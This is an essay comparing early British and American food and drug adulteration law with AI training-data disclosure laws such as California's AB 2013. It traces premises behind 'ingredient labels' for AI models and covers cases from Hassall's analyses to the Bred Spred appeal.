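# What early food and drug adulteration law suggests about labeling AI model ingredients

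## What a model is made of and why food labels are the comparison

Between 1820 and 1938, Britain and the United States developed laws against adulterated and falsely labeled food and medicine, including the US Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Today a California statute, AB 2013, and the European Union's AI Act require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, meaning the text, images, code and other material a model learns from. Supporters of these laws often call such a summary an ingredients label for AI.

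The older law supplies three terms. Adulteration is a defect in the product, in which something harmful, inferior or foreign has been added or something valuable removed, as when chalk is mixed into flour. Misbranding is a defect in what the label states or omits, whatever the quality of the product, as when good Ohio maple syrup is sold as Vermont syrup. An ingredient declaration is a legally required statement on the label of some or all of what the product contains.

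### How developers make a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers set up a network of connected, simple calculating units and run examples through it, rather than writing its rules by hand. Whenever the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. Those strengths are the weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. When training ends, the developer has a very large file of numbers.

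Few developers let outsiders see what went into that file. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so for the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which makes them a useful example. The team began with human-written text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, court opinions, patents, scientific papers and several large crawls of the web. It removed duplicates and personal information, then used three automatic classifiers to score 7.75 billion web documents for quality. Those documents held about 6.75 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and only about a seventh of the tokens were rated in the top tier.

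The models then went through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Four of the six processed 22 trillion tokens each. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and produces a base model, which later stages refine.

About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's pretraining tokens were synthetic, meaning that a model generated them. For mathematics, the team collected about 250 million problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B write out solutions with their reasoning. The solutions came to roughly 1.2 trillion tokens. The team deliberately did not check them against reference answers. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict checking would throw those away and make the data less varied.

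Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and trains the existing model further, on less data, to change its behavior or skills. One kind uses worked examples of good answers. Another, reinforcement learning, has the model produce its own attempts and rewards the better ones. The reward may come from people's stated preferences (human feedback) or from a program that can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist models this way, in search, scientific reasoning and three other areas, and then merged their weights into one set.

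A developer can also skip most of this and start from an existing base model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of Swiss institutions did this with its own earlier models. The group started with the weights of Apertus 1.0, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens. It then trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, and the larger on another 2 trillion, before several rounds of fine-tuning. Both generations are publicly documented, so a reader can trace the models' training back to the beginning.

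That is not always so. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Users spotted references in it to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the use as part of an authorized commercial partnership. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning. A Cursor executive put the base model's share of the total computing at about a quarter, but computing is a doubtful measure of the base model's contribution because so much of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

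### In what sense these are ingredients

Pretraining text best fits the word "ingredient." It is the bulk material, and developers gather or buy it much as a bakery buys flour. But the text does not remain in the finished model the way flour remains in a loaf. Each document leaves only a slight influence on a great many numbers, the model's weights. The K2 Team's released training data take up 21.6 terabytes, while the weights of its largest model take up 758 gigabytes, about 3.5 percent as much.

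*AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators of the bill that became the California law, compares training to digestion. It says a model takes in data as people take in food, and each piece affects every part of the model. If the model is the eater, a training data summary looks more like a farmer's record of what an animal ate than the ingredient list on a packet. The committee adds that a developer who wants to remove a piece of data has to retrain the model from scratch. The comparison with cooking ingredients works well enough on this point, since eggs can't be removed from a baked cake either.

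Fine-tuning data are an ingredient too. A list in order of quantity would put them near the bottom, but quantity is a poor guide to their effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computing when the model is used. The word "ingredient" fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model writes much of the text involved during training. The developer supplies a set of tasks and a way of scoring the attempts, which are closer to a recipe and a taster than to ingredients.

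Synthetic data and inherited base models are compound ingredients, like the chocolate in a biscuit. An ingredient list can name all of them and still omit what they were made from. *K2-Horizon* names the models that generated its mathematical solutions, but a reader who wants to know what those models were trained on has to turn to Alibaba and OpenAI.

A model's weights are the finished product that a developer gives away or sells access to, and that a label would describe. They become an ingredient only when another developer starts from them, as flour is the miller's product and the baker's raw material. Most people use models as part of a larger product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, and a list of training data covers none of those additions.

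### Who first drew the comparison

The present laws draw on two proposals from 2018, only one of which used food as its comparison. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. It proposed that whoever creates a dataset answer questions about why it exists, what it contains and how they collected it. It also drew a parallel with clinical trials. Later advocates seldom repeat the paper's caveat that a datasheet is not meant to serve as proof of what a dataset contains.

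Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) introduced the comparison with food labels in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*. They called data "a fundamental ingredient in AI" and modeled their label on the Nutrition Facts panel that a 1990 US law required on packaged food. Their prototype had seven modules, ranging from a plain description of the file to statistical models of its contents. They tested it on one dataset, from the news organization ProPublica, and limited it to tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. They intended the label for specialists choosing a dataset before building a model, not for people buying a finished one.

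The Transparency Coalition, an American advocacy group that worked on AB 2013 with its sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, aims the label at a new audience, the public. In *Big win for AI transparency* (2024), its co-founder Rob Eleveld likens the new disclosures to the nutrition label on a cereal box. The comparison is slightly off, because a nutrition panel gives measured properties of the food as sold, such as its calories and salt, whereas AB 2013 requires what amounts to an ingredient list: where datasets came from, how large they are and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. The coalition's *FAQ* on trade secrets makes a more exact comparison, calling datasets "the flour, eggs, and water" and noting that even Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on the can.

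In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the California and EU requirements in part to academics who called for "nutrition facts" for AI. They think the idea was borrowed too quickly, because few of those who borrowed it looked at how well food labels work.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for labeling AI models is that food and drug laws protected buyers by making sellers declare what they sold, that AI models resemble food and medicine in the ways that matter, and that similar laws will therefore protect the people who use AI. The resemblance has to hold in five respects. The campaigners do not number them, but their documents and the legislative analyses rely on all five.

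1. *Buyers cannot see what a product contains, and sellers profit from that.* The evidence for the first half is good. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 entries for language models on what their developers had disclosed about pretraining. Of the 27 whose developers had published the weights but not the full means of reproducing them, 23 gave the size of the data, five explained how the developer acquired it, and none gave its make-up by subject. The profit is harder to document. The Transparency Coalition suggests that secrecy shields developers who used unlicensed work from copyright claims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) quotes a finding that many companies keep no record of their training data even internally, for fear of what they would find. A grocer who put chalk in the flour at least knew it was there.

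2. *Knowing what a product contains lets a buyer predict what it will do.* The Assembly committee put this as strongly as anyone could, writing that whether a model's outputs are useful and fair "depends entirely on the data used to train it." That is too strong. The K2 Team pretrained models of several sizes on one corpus, and before the final stage of training the largest of these scored 79.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 73.0 for the smallest. Shen and colleagues point out that developers can also correct for lopsided data during training, so that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. The Transparency Coalition's own case pulls two ways here. To show that data are no trade secret, it argues that many systems learned from the same few datasets and that the skill lies in the preparation. If so, a list of those datasets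 will not help a buyer much in telling one system from another. The weaker claim, that contents have some bearing on behavior, is hard to dispute.

3. *Someone can check a label against the product or its maker.* A chemist can test a sample of milk without the dairy's help. With a model, Shen and colleagues judge it extremely challenging to verify even basic facts about the data from the weights alone, because a model can retain a text without ever reproducing it. And no amount of questioning a model will reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. The other route goes through the developer's own records, and the Transparency Coalition's *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* looks forward to outside auditors who verify the source and quality of the data.

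4. *Someone can punish false labels, and does.* The Transparency Coalition expects a legal duty of disclosure to weed out bad actors, since a developer who published a deceptive description would be breaking the law. Shen and colleagues observe that AB 2013 gives no particular agency the job of enforcing it. They add that an honest disclosure can expose a developer to copyright and privacy suits that may cost far more than the penalty for staying silent.

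5. *Someone acts on the information in labels.* Irwin told both committees that consumers could use the summaries to compare competing systems. For food there is survey evidence of this kind: Holland and colleagues cite one poll in which more than 80 percent of consumers said they looked at the Nutrition Facts panel when deciding what to buy or eat, and another, five years after the panel became compulsory, in which about a third had stopped buying some food because of it. Nothing comparable yet supports the claim for training data, and Shen and colleagues doubt that most people will find the summaries usable. The reader who matters need not be a shopper, however. The California Labor Federation backed the bill on behalf of workers, whose employers may use AI to decide whom to hire and how to rate them, and who have no say in which model the employer buys.

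## How the pure food and drug laws came about, 1820 to 1906

English pamphleteers were complaining about adulterated food in the eighteenth century, but Parliament didn't pass its first general law against it until 1860, and the US Congress didn't pass one until 1906. Buyers in both countries had long been unable to see what they were getting. The first of the five premises, that contents are hidden and sellers profit from it, therefore can't by itself explain when the laws passed or which products they covered.

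### Britain, 1820 to 1875

Adulteration paid well. In mid-Victorian Britain, a dairyman who bought milk at three pence a quart and sold it at four could raise his profit by 40 percent by adding 10 percent water, according to *Cuando alimentarse era peligroso para la salud* (Canales and Carbajal, 2012). As towns grew, more people bought their food from shops and fewer knew how it was made. Atkins (1991), in *Sophistication detected*, thinks townspeople probably had little choice of where to buy and little room to complain, rather than simply being gullible. Many of the poorest owed money to the shopkeeper who was cheating them.

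Parliament had passed laws against adulterating tea, coffee, tobacco, hops and sugar, but only to protect the taxes on those goods. Only bread had acts of its own, passed in 1822 and 1836.

Friedrich Accum, a German chemist working in London, gave the complaints a scientific basis. His 1820 treatise listed adulterations he had found by analysis, many of them poisonous, and caused a surge of public interest. The next year a scandal over alleged thefts from a library ruined his reputation, and he left the country. Atkins blames commercial interests for the smear. More than twenty years passed before the subject came back.

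What brought it back most forcefully was an argument about coffee. In May 1850 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Wood, told Parliament that nobody could detect chicory, a cheap roasted root, in ground coffee. Arthur Hill Hassall, a doctor who had just published a book on microscopic anatomy, showed that a microscope could. Thomas Wakley, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, then hired Hassall to examine the food, drink and drugs on sale in London. From 1851 to 1854 the journal published the results, under the name of the Analytical Sanitary Commission. Two trusted buyers bought the samples anonymously, Hassall and a chemist, Henry Letheby, analyzed them, and the journal printed the names and addresses of honest and dishonest sellers alike. Canales and Carbajal have added up the results:

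| Product | Samples | Adulterated | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 49 | 49 | Alum, a salt that whitens the loaf |
| Mustard | 42 | 42 | Wheat flour colored with turmeric |
| Coffee | 203 | 168 | Chicory |
| Colored sweets | 101 | 87 | Poisonous colorings, especially metallic ones |
| Milk | 26 | 11 | Water |
| All products | 2,077 | 1,265 | |

The overall rate of 61 percent is less reliable than it looks. It counts all 87 samples of sugar as adulterated, but Hassall concluded in *Food Adulterations* (1855) that sellers had added flour or starch to only six of them. Most of the others had mites, fungus or traces of flour. Correcting for sugar alone lowers the rate to 57 percent. The sampling was uneven too. The buyers bought a lot of coffee because it was in the news, but relatively little bread, even though everyone ate it. They bought all their milk in the well-off West End,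 so the milk figure is probably too low. Still, traders had strong reasons to discredit *The Lancet*, and none of the few lawsuits they brought against it succeeded.

Hassall also recorded an early trial of labeling. The government had just allowed grocers to sell coffee mixed with chicory if the packet carried the words "Mixture of Chicory and Coffee." His buyers asked for coffee and received 34 packets, of which 31 contained chicory. Ten of those had no label. After *The Lancet* reported this, the buyers returned to the same shops. This time 25 packets contained chicory and only two of those lacked the label, an omission that carried a £100 fine. But the number of labeled packets of the mixture sold to buyers who had asked for coffee rose from 21 to 23. Hassall credited his report with making dealers more careful, but conceded that they were still passing off the mixture as coffee as widely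 as before. When the journal checked again in 1857, most of the packets containing chicory had labels that complied with the law but were hard to read.

*The Lancet*'s campaign forced the House of Commons to set up a select committee, which heard from scientists, manufacturers and shopkeepers. It reported that adulteration "widely prevails" (quoted in The Victorian Web). The trades then organized against any law. London's grocers had formed an association in 1856, chiefly to seek lower taxes on tea, sugar and coffee. The next year its president called a meeting to oppose a bill that he thought would put officials with inquisitorial powers in every district. Leaders of the pharmacists' society argued that Hassall had confused adulteration with the ordinary impurities of manufacture. They had a point about some drugs, but several of them also made or sold drugs wholesale. The bill was mild,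 leaving out medicines and punishing only sellers who knew their goods were adulterated. Its sponsor withdrew it before the second reading, with tradesmen filling the public galleries.

In October 1858 Joseph Neal, who made sweets in Bradford, ran out of the powdered gypsum he used to stretch his peppermint lozenges. Sugar cost sixpence halfpenny a pound and gypsum a halfpenny. He sent his lodger to a druggist in nearby Shipley, where an assistant who had been in the job a few weeks took twelve pounds of arsenic from the wrong cask. The cask's only label was on the bottom. A market trader sold about a thousand of the lozenges in a day. Some twenty people died and more than two hundred fell ill. The court convicted nobody. Canales and Carbajal regard the disaster as a foreseeable result of how the food and drug trades worked, since a maker of sweets routinely bought white powder from a man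 who also stocked poison.

Parliament passed an Adulteration Act two years later. The Wellcome Library's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster*, written in 1860, gives reasoning very close to the first premise: the public suffered from adulterations it could not detect, so local bodies should have the power to appoint someone who could. The Act did not require them to use this power, and they appointed seven analysts in the whole United Kingdom in twelve years. One of them, Charles Cameron in Dublin, oversaw the testing of five times as many milk samples over the next decade as the rest of the country combined. The Act's penalty was £5. Its clause on harmful ingredients applied only to sellers who knew about them, so it would not have applied to Neal, who evidently did not know, since he tasted his own lozenges and was sick.

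Some traders found they could make money by promising purity. Canales and Carbajal begin their study with an 1863 notice in *The Times* for a restaurant near Leicester Square that promised dinners, teas and wines free of adulteration.

The Act of 1872 raised the penalties and provided for analysts to take samples. In 1874, a second select committee found that milk had improved wherever local authorities enforced the Act. It also found that some analysts had set their standards too high, and that courts had convicted retailers for water that a farmer or wholesaler had added. Prosecutors still had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. A later account in the Wellcome Library describes endless arguments between expert witnesses over what counted as adulterated, and says the defense could usually find experts.

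The Act of 1875 dealt with both difficulties. It became an offense to sell customers something other than what they had asked for, whether or not it harmed them, and every local authority had to appoint an analyst or share a neighbor's. Sellers became liable for their goods regardless of what they knew or intended, which Atkins calls the trade's biggest defeat. By the end of the 1880s bread, beer and tea were almost free of adulteration, though milk was not. Atkins attributes part of this improvement to better laboratory methods and a new profession of analysts, so the wording of the Act was not the only cause.

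### The United States, 1848 to 1906

Congress began in 1848 with a law against adulterated imported medicines. It left domestic food and drugs mostly to the states, whose older laws dealt with single products such as bread or beef.

After the Civil War, refrigerated rail cars brought beef from Chicago to New York, canneries sold fruit out of season, and manufacturers introduced margarine, glucose and alum baking powder. In a survey of American food and drug regulation, the economist Marc Law points out that manufacturers used chemistry to cheapen food in ways customers could not notice, such as putting glucose in maple syrup, while experts used it to get better at detecting the adulteration.

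Nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900. Most of these laws aimed to make sellers declare mixtures on the label. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) reports that only half of the laws named an agency to enforce them, and that little enforcement took place in the other states. Law and Libecap attribute this to small governments with small budgets, and found little evidence that manufacturers had corrupted the regulators. No state could do anything about goods that came from another state in an unopened package. Companies that sold nationally complained that every state's rules were different, and the director of a large Chicago wholesaler told Congress that a merchant needed a lawyer for each state.

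The federal margarine law of 1886 grew instead out of opposition from dairy farmers, who wanted to stop margarine, which was much cheaper than butter and popular with working-class families. Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and charged manufacturers $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48. The law also required makers to mark and stamp the product, which would have been enough to prevent anyone from selling it as butter. But the tax applied to all margarine, including what grocers sold under its own name.

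Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906, according to the FDA's *Part I*, a history of the 1906 Act. Law and Libecap attribute the failures largely to fights between producers. Corn and hog farmers backed an 1890 bill because they wanted to stop rivals from stretching lard with cottonseed oil. A weakened version passed the Senate in 1892, but representatives of the cottonseed interests blocked it in the House. Makers of cream of tartar baking powder wanted wording that would hurt alum baking powder, while makers of alum powder wanted a guarantee that the wording wouldn't hurt their product. By 1900, one group or the other would have opposed any wording.

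The most bitter dispute was over whiskey. Distillers in Kentucky and three other states made "straight" whiskey, while firms in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio sold cheaper blends, which were taking over the market. Several bills would have made the blenders state on the label what their whiskey contained. The blenders' trade association argued that this would expose valuable trade secrets, and it defeated the bills. Makers of patent medicines, which were sold without a prescription, fought any bill that covered their products. Newspapers, which depended on advertising for these medicines, also fought the bills.

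Harvey Wiley spent years trying to break the deadlock. He ran the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, which had been publishing studies of adulteration since 1887 and would probably enforce any federal law. In the early 1900s he fed preservatives to volunteers from the department's staff and recorded the effects on their digestion. The press followed the trials closely, and the volunteers became known as the "poison squad." The trials addressed a real scientific dispute, since doctors had disagreed before Congress about preservatives such as borax and salicylic acid. Wiley also campaigned, speaking regularly to women's clubs about adulteration and building a coalition that included the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, the National Consumers' League and the American Medical Association.

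In the autumn of 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams published a series on patent medicines in *Collier's*. He estimated that Americans would spend $75 million on them that year and that much of what they swallowed would be alcohol and opiates. Wiley had helped with the material, and his bureau supplied chemical analyses to groups pursuing the matter. The American Medical Association reprinted the articles for doctors, and Congress received many petitions. Mark Sullivan also described in *Collier's* how the medicine makers used their advertising to keep newspapers on their side.

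Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book early in 1906. Sinclair wanted readers to be angry about the treatment of immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Readers were angrier about the meat, which in the novel includes moldy sausage that Europe has sent back and "potted chicken" with no chicken in it.

On June 21, 1906, Representative James Mann of Illinois showed the House a bottle of cherries picked green, bleached with acid and dyed with what he called a poisonous aniline color. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Pure Food and Drug Act* quotes his speech. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Act on June 30, along with a separate law on meat inspection. The Act applied to goods crossing state lines and relied mainly on truthful labels. Makers of food and medicine did not need approval before selling a product.

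### Who wanted the laws

Historians and economists have offered three main accounts of where the 1906 Act came from, and each has a different beneficiary.

In the first, the law served consumers who could not judge quality for themselves. According to Law and Libecap, a congressman argued in 1885 that a man who buys a shoe with a paper sole finds out when he wears it and can shop elsewhere, but a man who eats adulterated food may never find out, because detecting it takes a scientist. Economists now call the shoe an experience good and the food a credence good. Brands and repeat business can keep sellers of experience goods honest, but they do much less for credence goods, because buyers don't learn they were cheated.

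In the second account, the main part was that of producers who wanted the government to handicap their competitors, as the dairy farmers did with margarine. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that large national manufacturers used federal law to burden smaller local firms. In the third account, officials who wanted bigger agencies and journalists who wanted readers frightened the public into demanding a law.

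Law and Libecap tested these accounts against Senate votes. They could find only two usable roll calls, one on March 3, 1903, on whether to take up a bill very similar to the later Act, and one on February 21, 1906, on the Act itself. Adams's articles appeared between the two votes. For each senator, they recorded party, general ideology and the interests in the home state. They measured those interests by how much patent medicine the state produced, how many doctors it had, whether it made straight or blended whiskey, whether it had large food manufacturers, and how much its residents paid in temperance union dues, a proxy for the reform movement. They then used probit regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the chance of a yes vote when the others stayed the same.

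In 1903, senators' votes clearly reflected producers' interests. Senators from states with blended whiskey or a large patent medicine industry were less likely to vote yes, while those from straight whiskey states were about 40 percentage points more likely to. The temperance union's strength had no statistically detectable effect. By 1906, blended whiskey and patent medicines no longer had a detectable effect, but the temperance union did. Union dues one standard deviation above the average were associated with an estimated increase of roughly 15 percentage points in the chance of a yes vote. Straight whiskey had as large an effect as before. The presence of large food manufacturers had no clear effect in either year, which fits poorly with Kolko's account.

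Law and Libecap conclude that all three accounts are partly right. In their account, disputes among producers had delayed the law, and journalists broke the deadlock by making it politically risky for a senator to side with the medicine trade. The evidence is consistent with that reading, but two votes can't establish it. The first was about whether to consider a bill and the second about whether to pass one, and much else happened in the three years between them, including Roosevelt's decision to back the law. The February vote is also a better test of Adams's influence than of Sinclair's, because Sinclair's book had barely reached the shops. Law and Libecap also grant that their result would look the same whether the press had informed consumers or misled them. They found plenty of evidence that sellers were cheating on ingredients, but much less that ordinary processed food was poisoning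 people.

Few of the 1906 law's backers got what they had wanted. Harvey Wiley, head of the Bureau of Chemistry, favored straight whiskey and food without preservatives, but the Secretary of Agriculture set up two boards that reduced his authority, and he resigned in 1912. His successors were career officials with no particular attachment to either industry. Margarine, blended whiskey and the other cheap substitutes stayed on sale. Consumers gained from better processed food, partly because the bureau gave manufacturers technical advice. They gained little on patent medicines, their original concern, because the bureau could seldom win those cases in court. The bureau secured its future, though it stayed small until the late 1930s.

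Coppin and High portray Wiley much less favorably in *The Politics of Purity* (1999). They argue that he was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from regulation, worked to have his own bureau put in charge of it, and then enforced the law selectively, rewarding companies that had supported him and punishing those that had not. Their chapters on whiskey, benzoate of soda, corn syrup and Coca-Cola follow the fights in which they say he did this.

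Hardly anyone disputes the favoritism, but an official can have selfish reasons for attacking a real fraud. Scholars disagree about whether the law had a real problem to solve. Coppin and High think it did not, because adulterated food had caused no health crisis and the only consumers campaigning were a few middle-class women. Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, replies that people who pay for maple syrup and get glucose have lost something even if they stay healthy. He adds that large, scattered groups always leave the campaigning to a few, and that courts of the time were reluctant to punish false claims about ingredients. Law is defending his own earlier work, but his reply is a good one. His study of state food laws also gives it some support, since it found that prices and consumption fitted the consumer-protection explanation better than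 its rivals.

### What this means for the first premise

Both halves of the first premise hold for food. Buyers could not see alum or water, and the dairyman's 40 percent shows what sellers gained. But hundreds of products had hidden contents, and Congress and Parliament did not treat them all alike. The general problem of hidden quality led to the core rule of the 1906 Act, that labels must be truthful. Scandal did much to bring patent medicines under the Act, after their makers had fought for years to stay out, and it led to a separate statute for meat. Rivalry between producers explains the tax on margarine and the long fight over what had to appear on a whiskey label.

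The groups on each side of AI disclosure resemble those in the food and drug debate. The Transparency Coalition and the California Labor Federation, which backed AB 2013, speak for people who can't inspect a model, as the women's clubs spoke for people who couldn't analyze syrup. Writers and artists are closer to the dairy farmers, because AI models compete with them. Unlike the dairy farmers, they also supply the ingredients, often without having agreed to. That helps explain why AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their data include copyrighted work, which is of little use to someone choosing a chatbot. On the other side, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing as the whiskey blenders had that it would expose trade secrets. Developers such as the K2 Team, which already publish their data, would be the counterparts of the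 straight whiskey distillers, since they would lose nothing if their rivals had to do the same. AB 2013's supporters had to make their case without a disaster like Bradford.

Sellers also do not always know what their products contain. Neal knew about the gypsum but not the arsenic, so an honest list of his ingredients would have named only sugar, gum, peppermint and gypsum. AI companies that keep no record of their training data are in the same position, and a law requiring them to publish a summary of it would first have to make them find out what it includes.

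## Adulteration and standards of purity

The British Act of 1875 and the American Act of 1906 both treated adulteration as a danger to health and as a fraud on the buyer, according to the FDA's *Food Standards and the Peanut Butter & Jelly Sandwich* (2000). To prove either, a prosecutor has to compare the product with a baseline, such as a safe version or the genuine article. The 1906 Act supplied baselines for drugs but hardly any for food, and similarly few exist for training data today.

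### The tests in the two Acts

Two sections of the UK Parliament's *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875* dealt with harm. Section 3 made it an offense to mix, color, stain or powder a food "so as to render the article injurious to health," intending it to be sold, or to sell such food. Section 4 prohibited drug mixtures that injured the drug's "quality or potency." The penalty was up to £50 for a first offense and up to six months' hard labor for a later one. A seller could escape conviction by showing that he did not know about the mixture and could not have found out with "reasonable diligence."

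Section 6, which dealt with fraud, prohibited the sale of any food or drug "not of the nature, substance, and quality of the article demanded" by the buyer, with a fine of up to £20. Ignorance was no excuse here unless the seller held a written warranty from his supplier. The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act Amendment Act, 1879*, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, barred sellers from arguing that an inspector who bought the food only to have it analyzed had lost nothing, or that the food was defective in quality but not in nature or substance.

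The law allowed exceptions, but a defendant had to prove that one applied. A maker could add a harmless ingredient needed to manufacture or transport the product, provided the aim was not to increase the product's weight or hide poor quality. The law also exempted proprietary medicines, patented foods, and anything "unavoidably mixed with some extraneous matter in the process of collection or preparation." Section 8 allowed a seller to supply a harmless mixture if it was labeled as mixed. Section 9 prohibited removing part of a food without telling the buyer.

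Section 7 of the U.S. Congress' *Pure food act* (1906) listed six conditions, any one of which made a food adulterated.

| Test for food in section 7 | Example | What a prosecutor had to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A substance mixed in so as to "reduce or lower or injuriously affect its quality or strength" | Water in milk | The food at its normal strength |
| A substance substituted for all or part of the article | Glucose in maple syrup | The genuine article |
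| Removal of all or part of a "valuable constituent" | Milk without its cream | The food's normal composition |
| Mixing, coloring, powdering, coating or staining that conceals "damage or inferiority" | Turmeric in mustard stretched with flour | A sound or better grade of the food |
| An "added poisonous or other added deleterious ingredient" that may make the food harmful | Arsenic | The health of the people who eat it |
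| "Filthy, decomposed, or putrid" material, or the product of a diseased animal | Moldy meat in sausage | Nothing beyond the material itself |

Chemists can use the first four tests only if they know what the food normally contains. Confectionery had a simpler rule, a list of banned materials. The first was terra alba, the powdered gypsum that Joseph Neal had sent for in Bradford. A prosecutor only had to show that the sweets contained it.

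### Standards for drugs, and none for most foods

The United States Pharmacopeia and the National Formulary were reference books, compiled by doctors and pharmacists, that described recognized medicines and gave tests for their strength and purity. A drug sold under a name in either book was adulterated if it failed the test in the edition then in force, unless the maker had plainly printed a different standard on the container. A drug was also adulterated if it fell below the "professed standard or quality" under which the maker sold it.

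Chemists wanted something similar for food. According to the FDA's *Food Standards and the 1906 Act*, the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists set up a committee under Harvey Wiley in 1897 to define ordinary foods. The committee set upper and lower limits for components such as ash, water and fat, and Congress funded the work from 1902. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld the quality standards in a law that kept poor tea out of the country. The ruling alarmed makers of blended whiskey and chemically preserved foods, who feared that standards would make their products illegal. Senators sympathetic to them cut the committee's funding and removed every provision for legal food standards from the pending bill. Five weeks before the Act became law, Wiley called this the opposition's "first great legislative victory."

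The standards the committee had already published remained as advice. Some states wrote them into law. In other states, defense lawyers could challenge them, and courts upheld some standards and rejected others. Congress itself defined butter in 1923 and allowed standards of quality for most canned goods in 1930, but it did not authorize general definitions of foods until the 1938 Act.

Section 8 of the 1906 Act widened the gap. Under its distinctive-name proviso, a mixture with no added poison counted as neither adulterated nor misbranded if it had its own distinctive name and the label gave the place of manufacture. Manufacturers could instead print "compound," "imitation" or "blend" on the package, but they disliked doing so. In its 1916 ruling on Coca-Cola, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a purely fanciful name could qualify for the proviso, but that calling imitation coffee "X's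 Coffee" would not make it lawful.

The advisory standard for jam was at least 45 pounds of fruit to 55 pounds of sugar, according to the FDA's *Advisory Food Standards under the 1906 Act*. By 1919 Robert Douglas had patented a process for refining pectin, the substance that makes jam set, which let manufacturers make jelly without fruit. In 1924 officials offered not to act against products with 25 to 45 pounds of fruit if the label called them compounds. Many companies preferred to invent names. Glaser, Crandell of Chicago, for example, sold a line of low-fruit spreads in expensive glass jars as Bred Spred.

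Strawberry Bred Spred contained 17 parts of strawberries to 55 of sugar, a little over a third of the fruit in standard jam. The rest was water, with small amounts of pectin and tartaric acid. The government seized ten cases. It did not object to the name but argued that the mixing concealed the product's inferiority and that Bred Spred was an imitation of jam. The trial judge ruled for the company, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *United States v. Ten Cases, More or Less, Bred Spred* (1931). "Inferior to what?" Judge Booth asked. The government had not shown that the strawberries, sugar or pectin were damaged or low-grade. Containing fewer strawberries than jam did not make Bred Spred inferior to jam, and there was no evidence that the company was passing it off as jam.

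The imitation charge failed for lack of evidence. Whether one food imitates another depends on how it looks, tastes and smells, and the government's lawyers had shown jars of both products to the trial court but had not brought them to the appeals court. The ruling therefore did not rest on the proviso. The proviso had mattered earlier, because it gave the company good reason to sell a product that was not called jam and so had no recipe to meet.

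The National Library of Medicine's *Alleged adulteration and misbranding of Bred Spred* records that the government lost another appeal over raspberry Bred Spred. The Department of Justice declined to take the matter to the Supreme Court, and officials recommended that Congress repeal the proviso. *Encouraging a Broader Narrative of American Pure Food Legislation* (Gordon, 2015) lists other deceptive goods that remained legal, including plain noodles in yellow cellophane that made them look like egg noodles.

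The 1938 Act abolished the proviso and required a food's label to give its common or usual name, as the FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* explains. It also authorized standards of identity, which define what a product sold under a given name must contain. Officials could issue one whenever doing so would "promote honesty and fair dealing in the interest of consumers." The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Issues Associated with FDA Standards of Identity* traces this power to the government's failure in court against imitation foods. Bettencourt's *Bread and Butter Policy* (2022) describes the change as a move from telling manufacturers what not to do to telling them what to do.

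### How much poison makes a food adulterated

The test for added poison did not require a recipe, but people disagreed about whether a trace was enough to make food adulterated. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Company* (1914), concerned 625 sacks of flour that the mill had whitened with nitrogen peroxide gas. The government said the gas left poisonous residues amounting to 1.8 parts per million, measured as nitrogen. Government witnesses thought the residues might harm people, while the mill's witnesses thought they could not. The trial judge told the jury that only the kind of substance mattered, regardless of quantity, and the jury found the flour adulterated.

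The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong. Congress had banned only those added poisons that might make the food injurious to health, so the government had to show that the amount in this flour could hurt somebody. But the Court required only that the flour might possibly injure someone among all the people who eat it in bread, cake and gravy, including the old and the sick.

The Court also cited an English case under the 1875 Act about peas that had kept their color because of added copper sulfate. The appeal judge had explained that the copper sulfate had to make the peas themselves harmful, and that it was not enough for the copper sulfate alone to be harmful.

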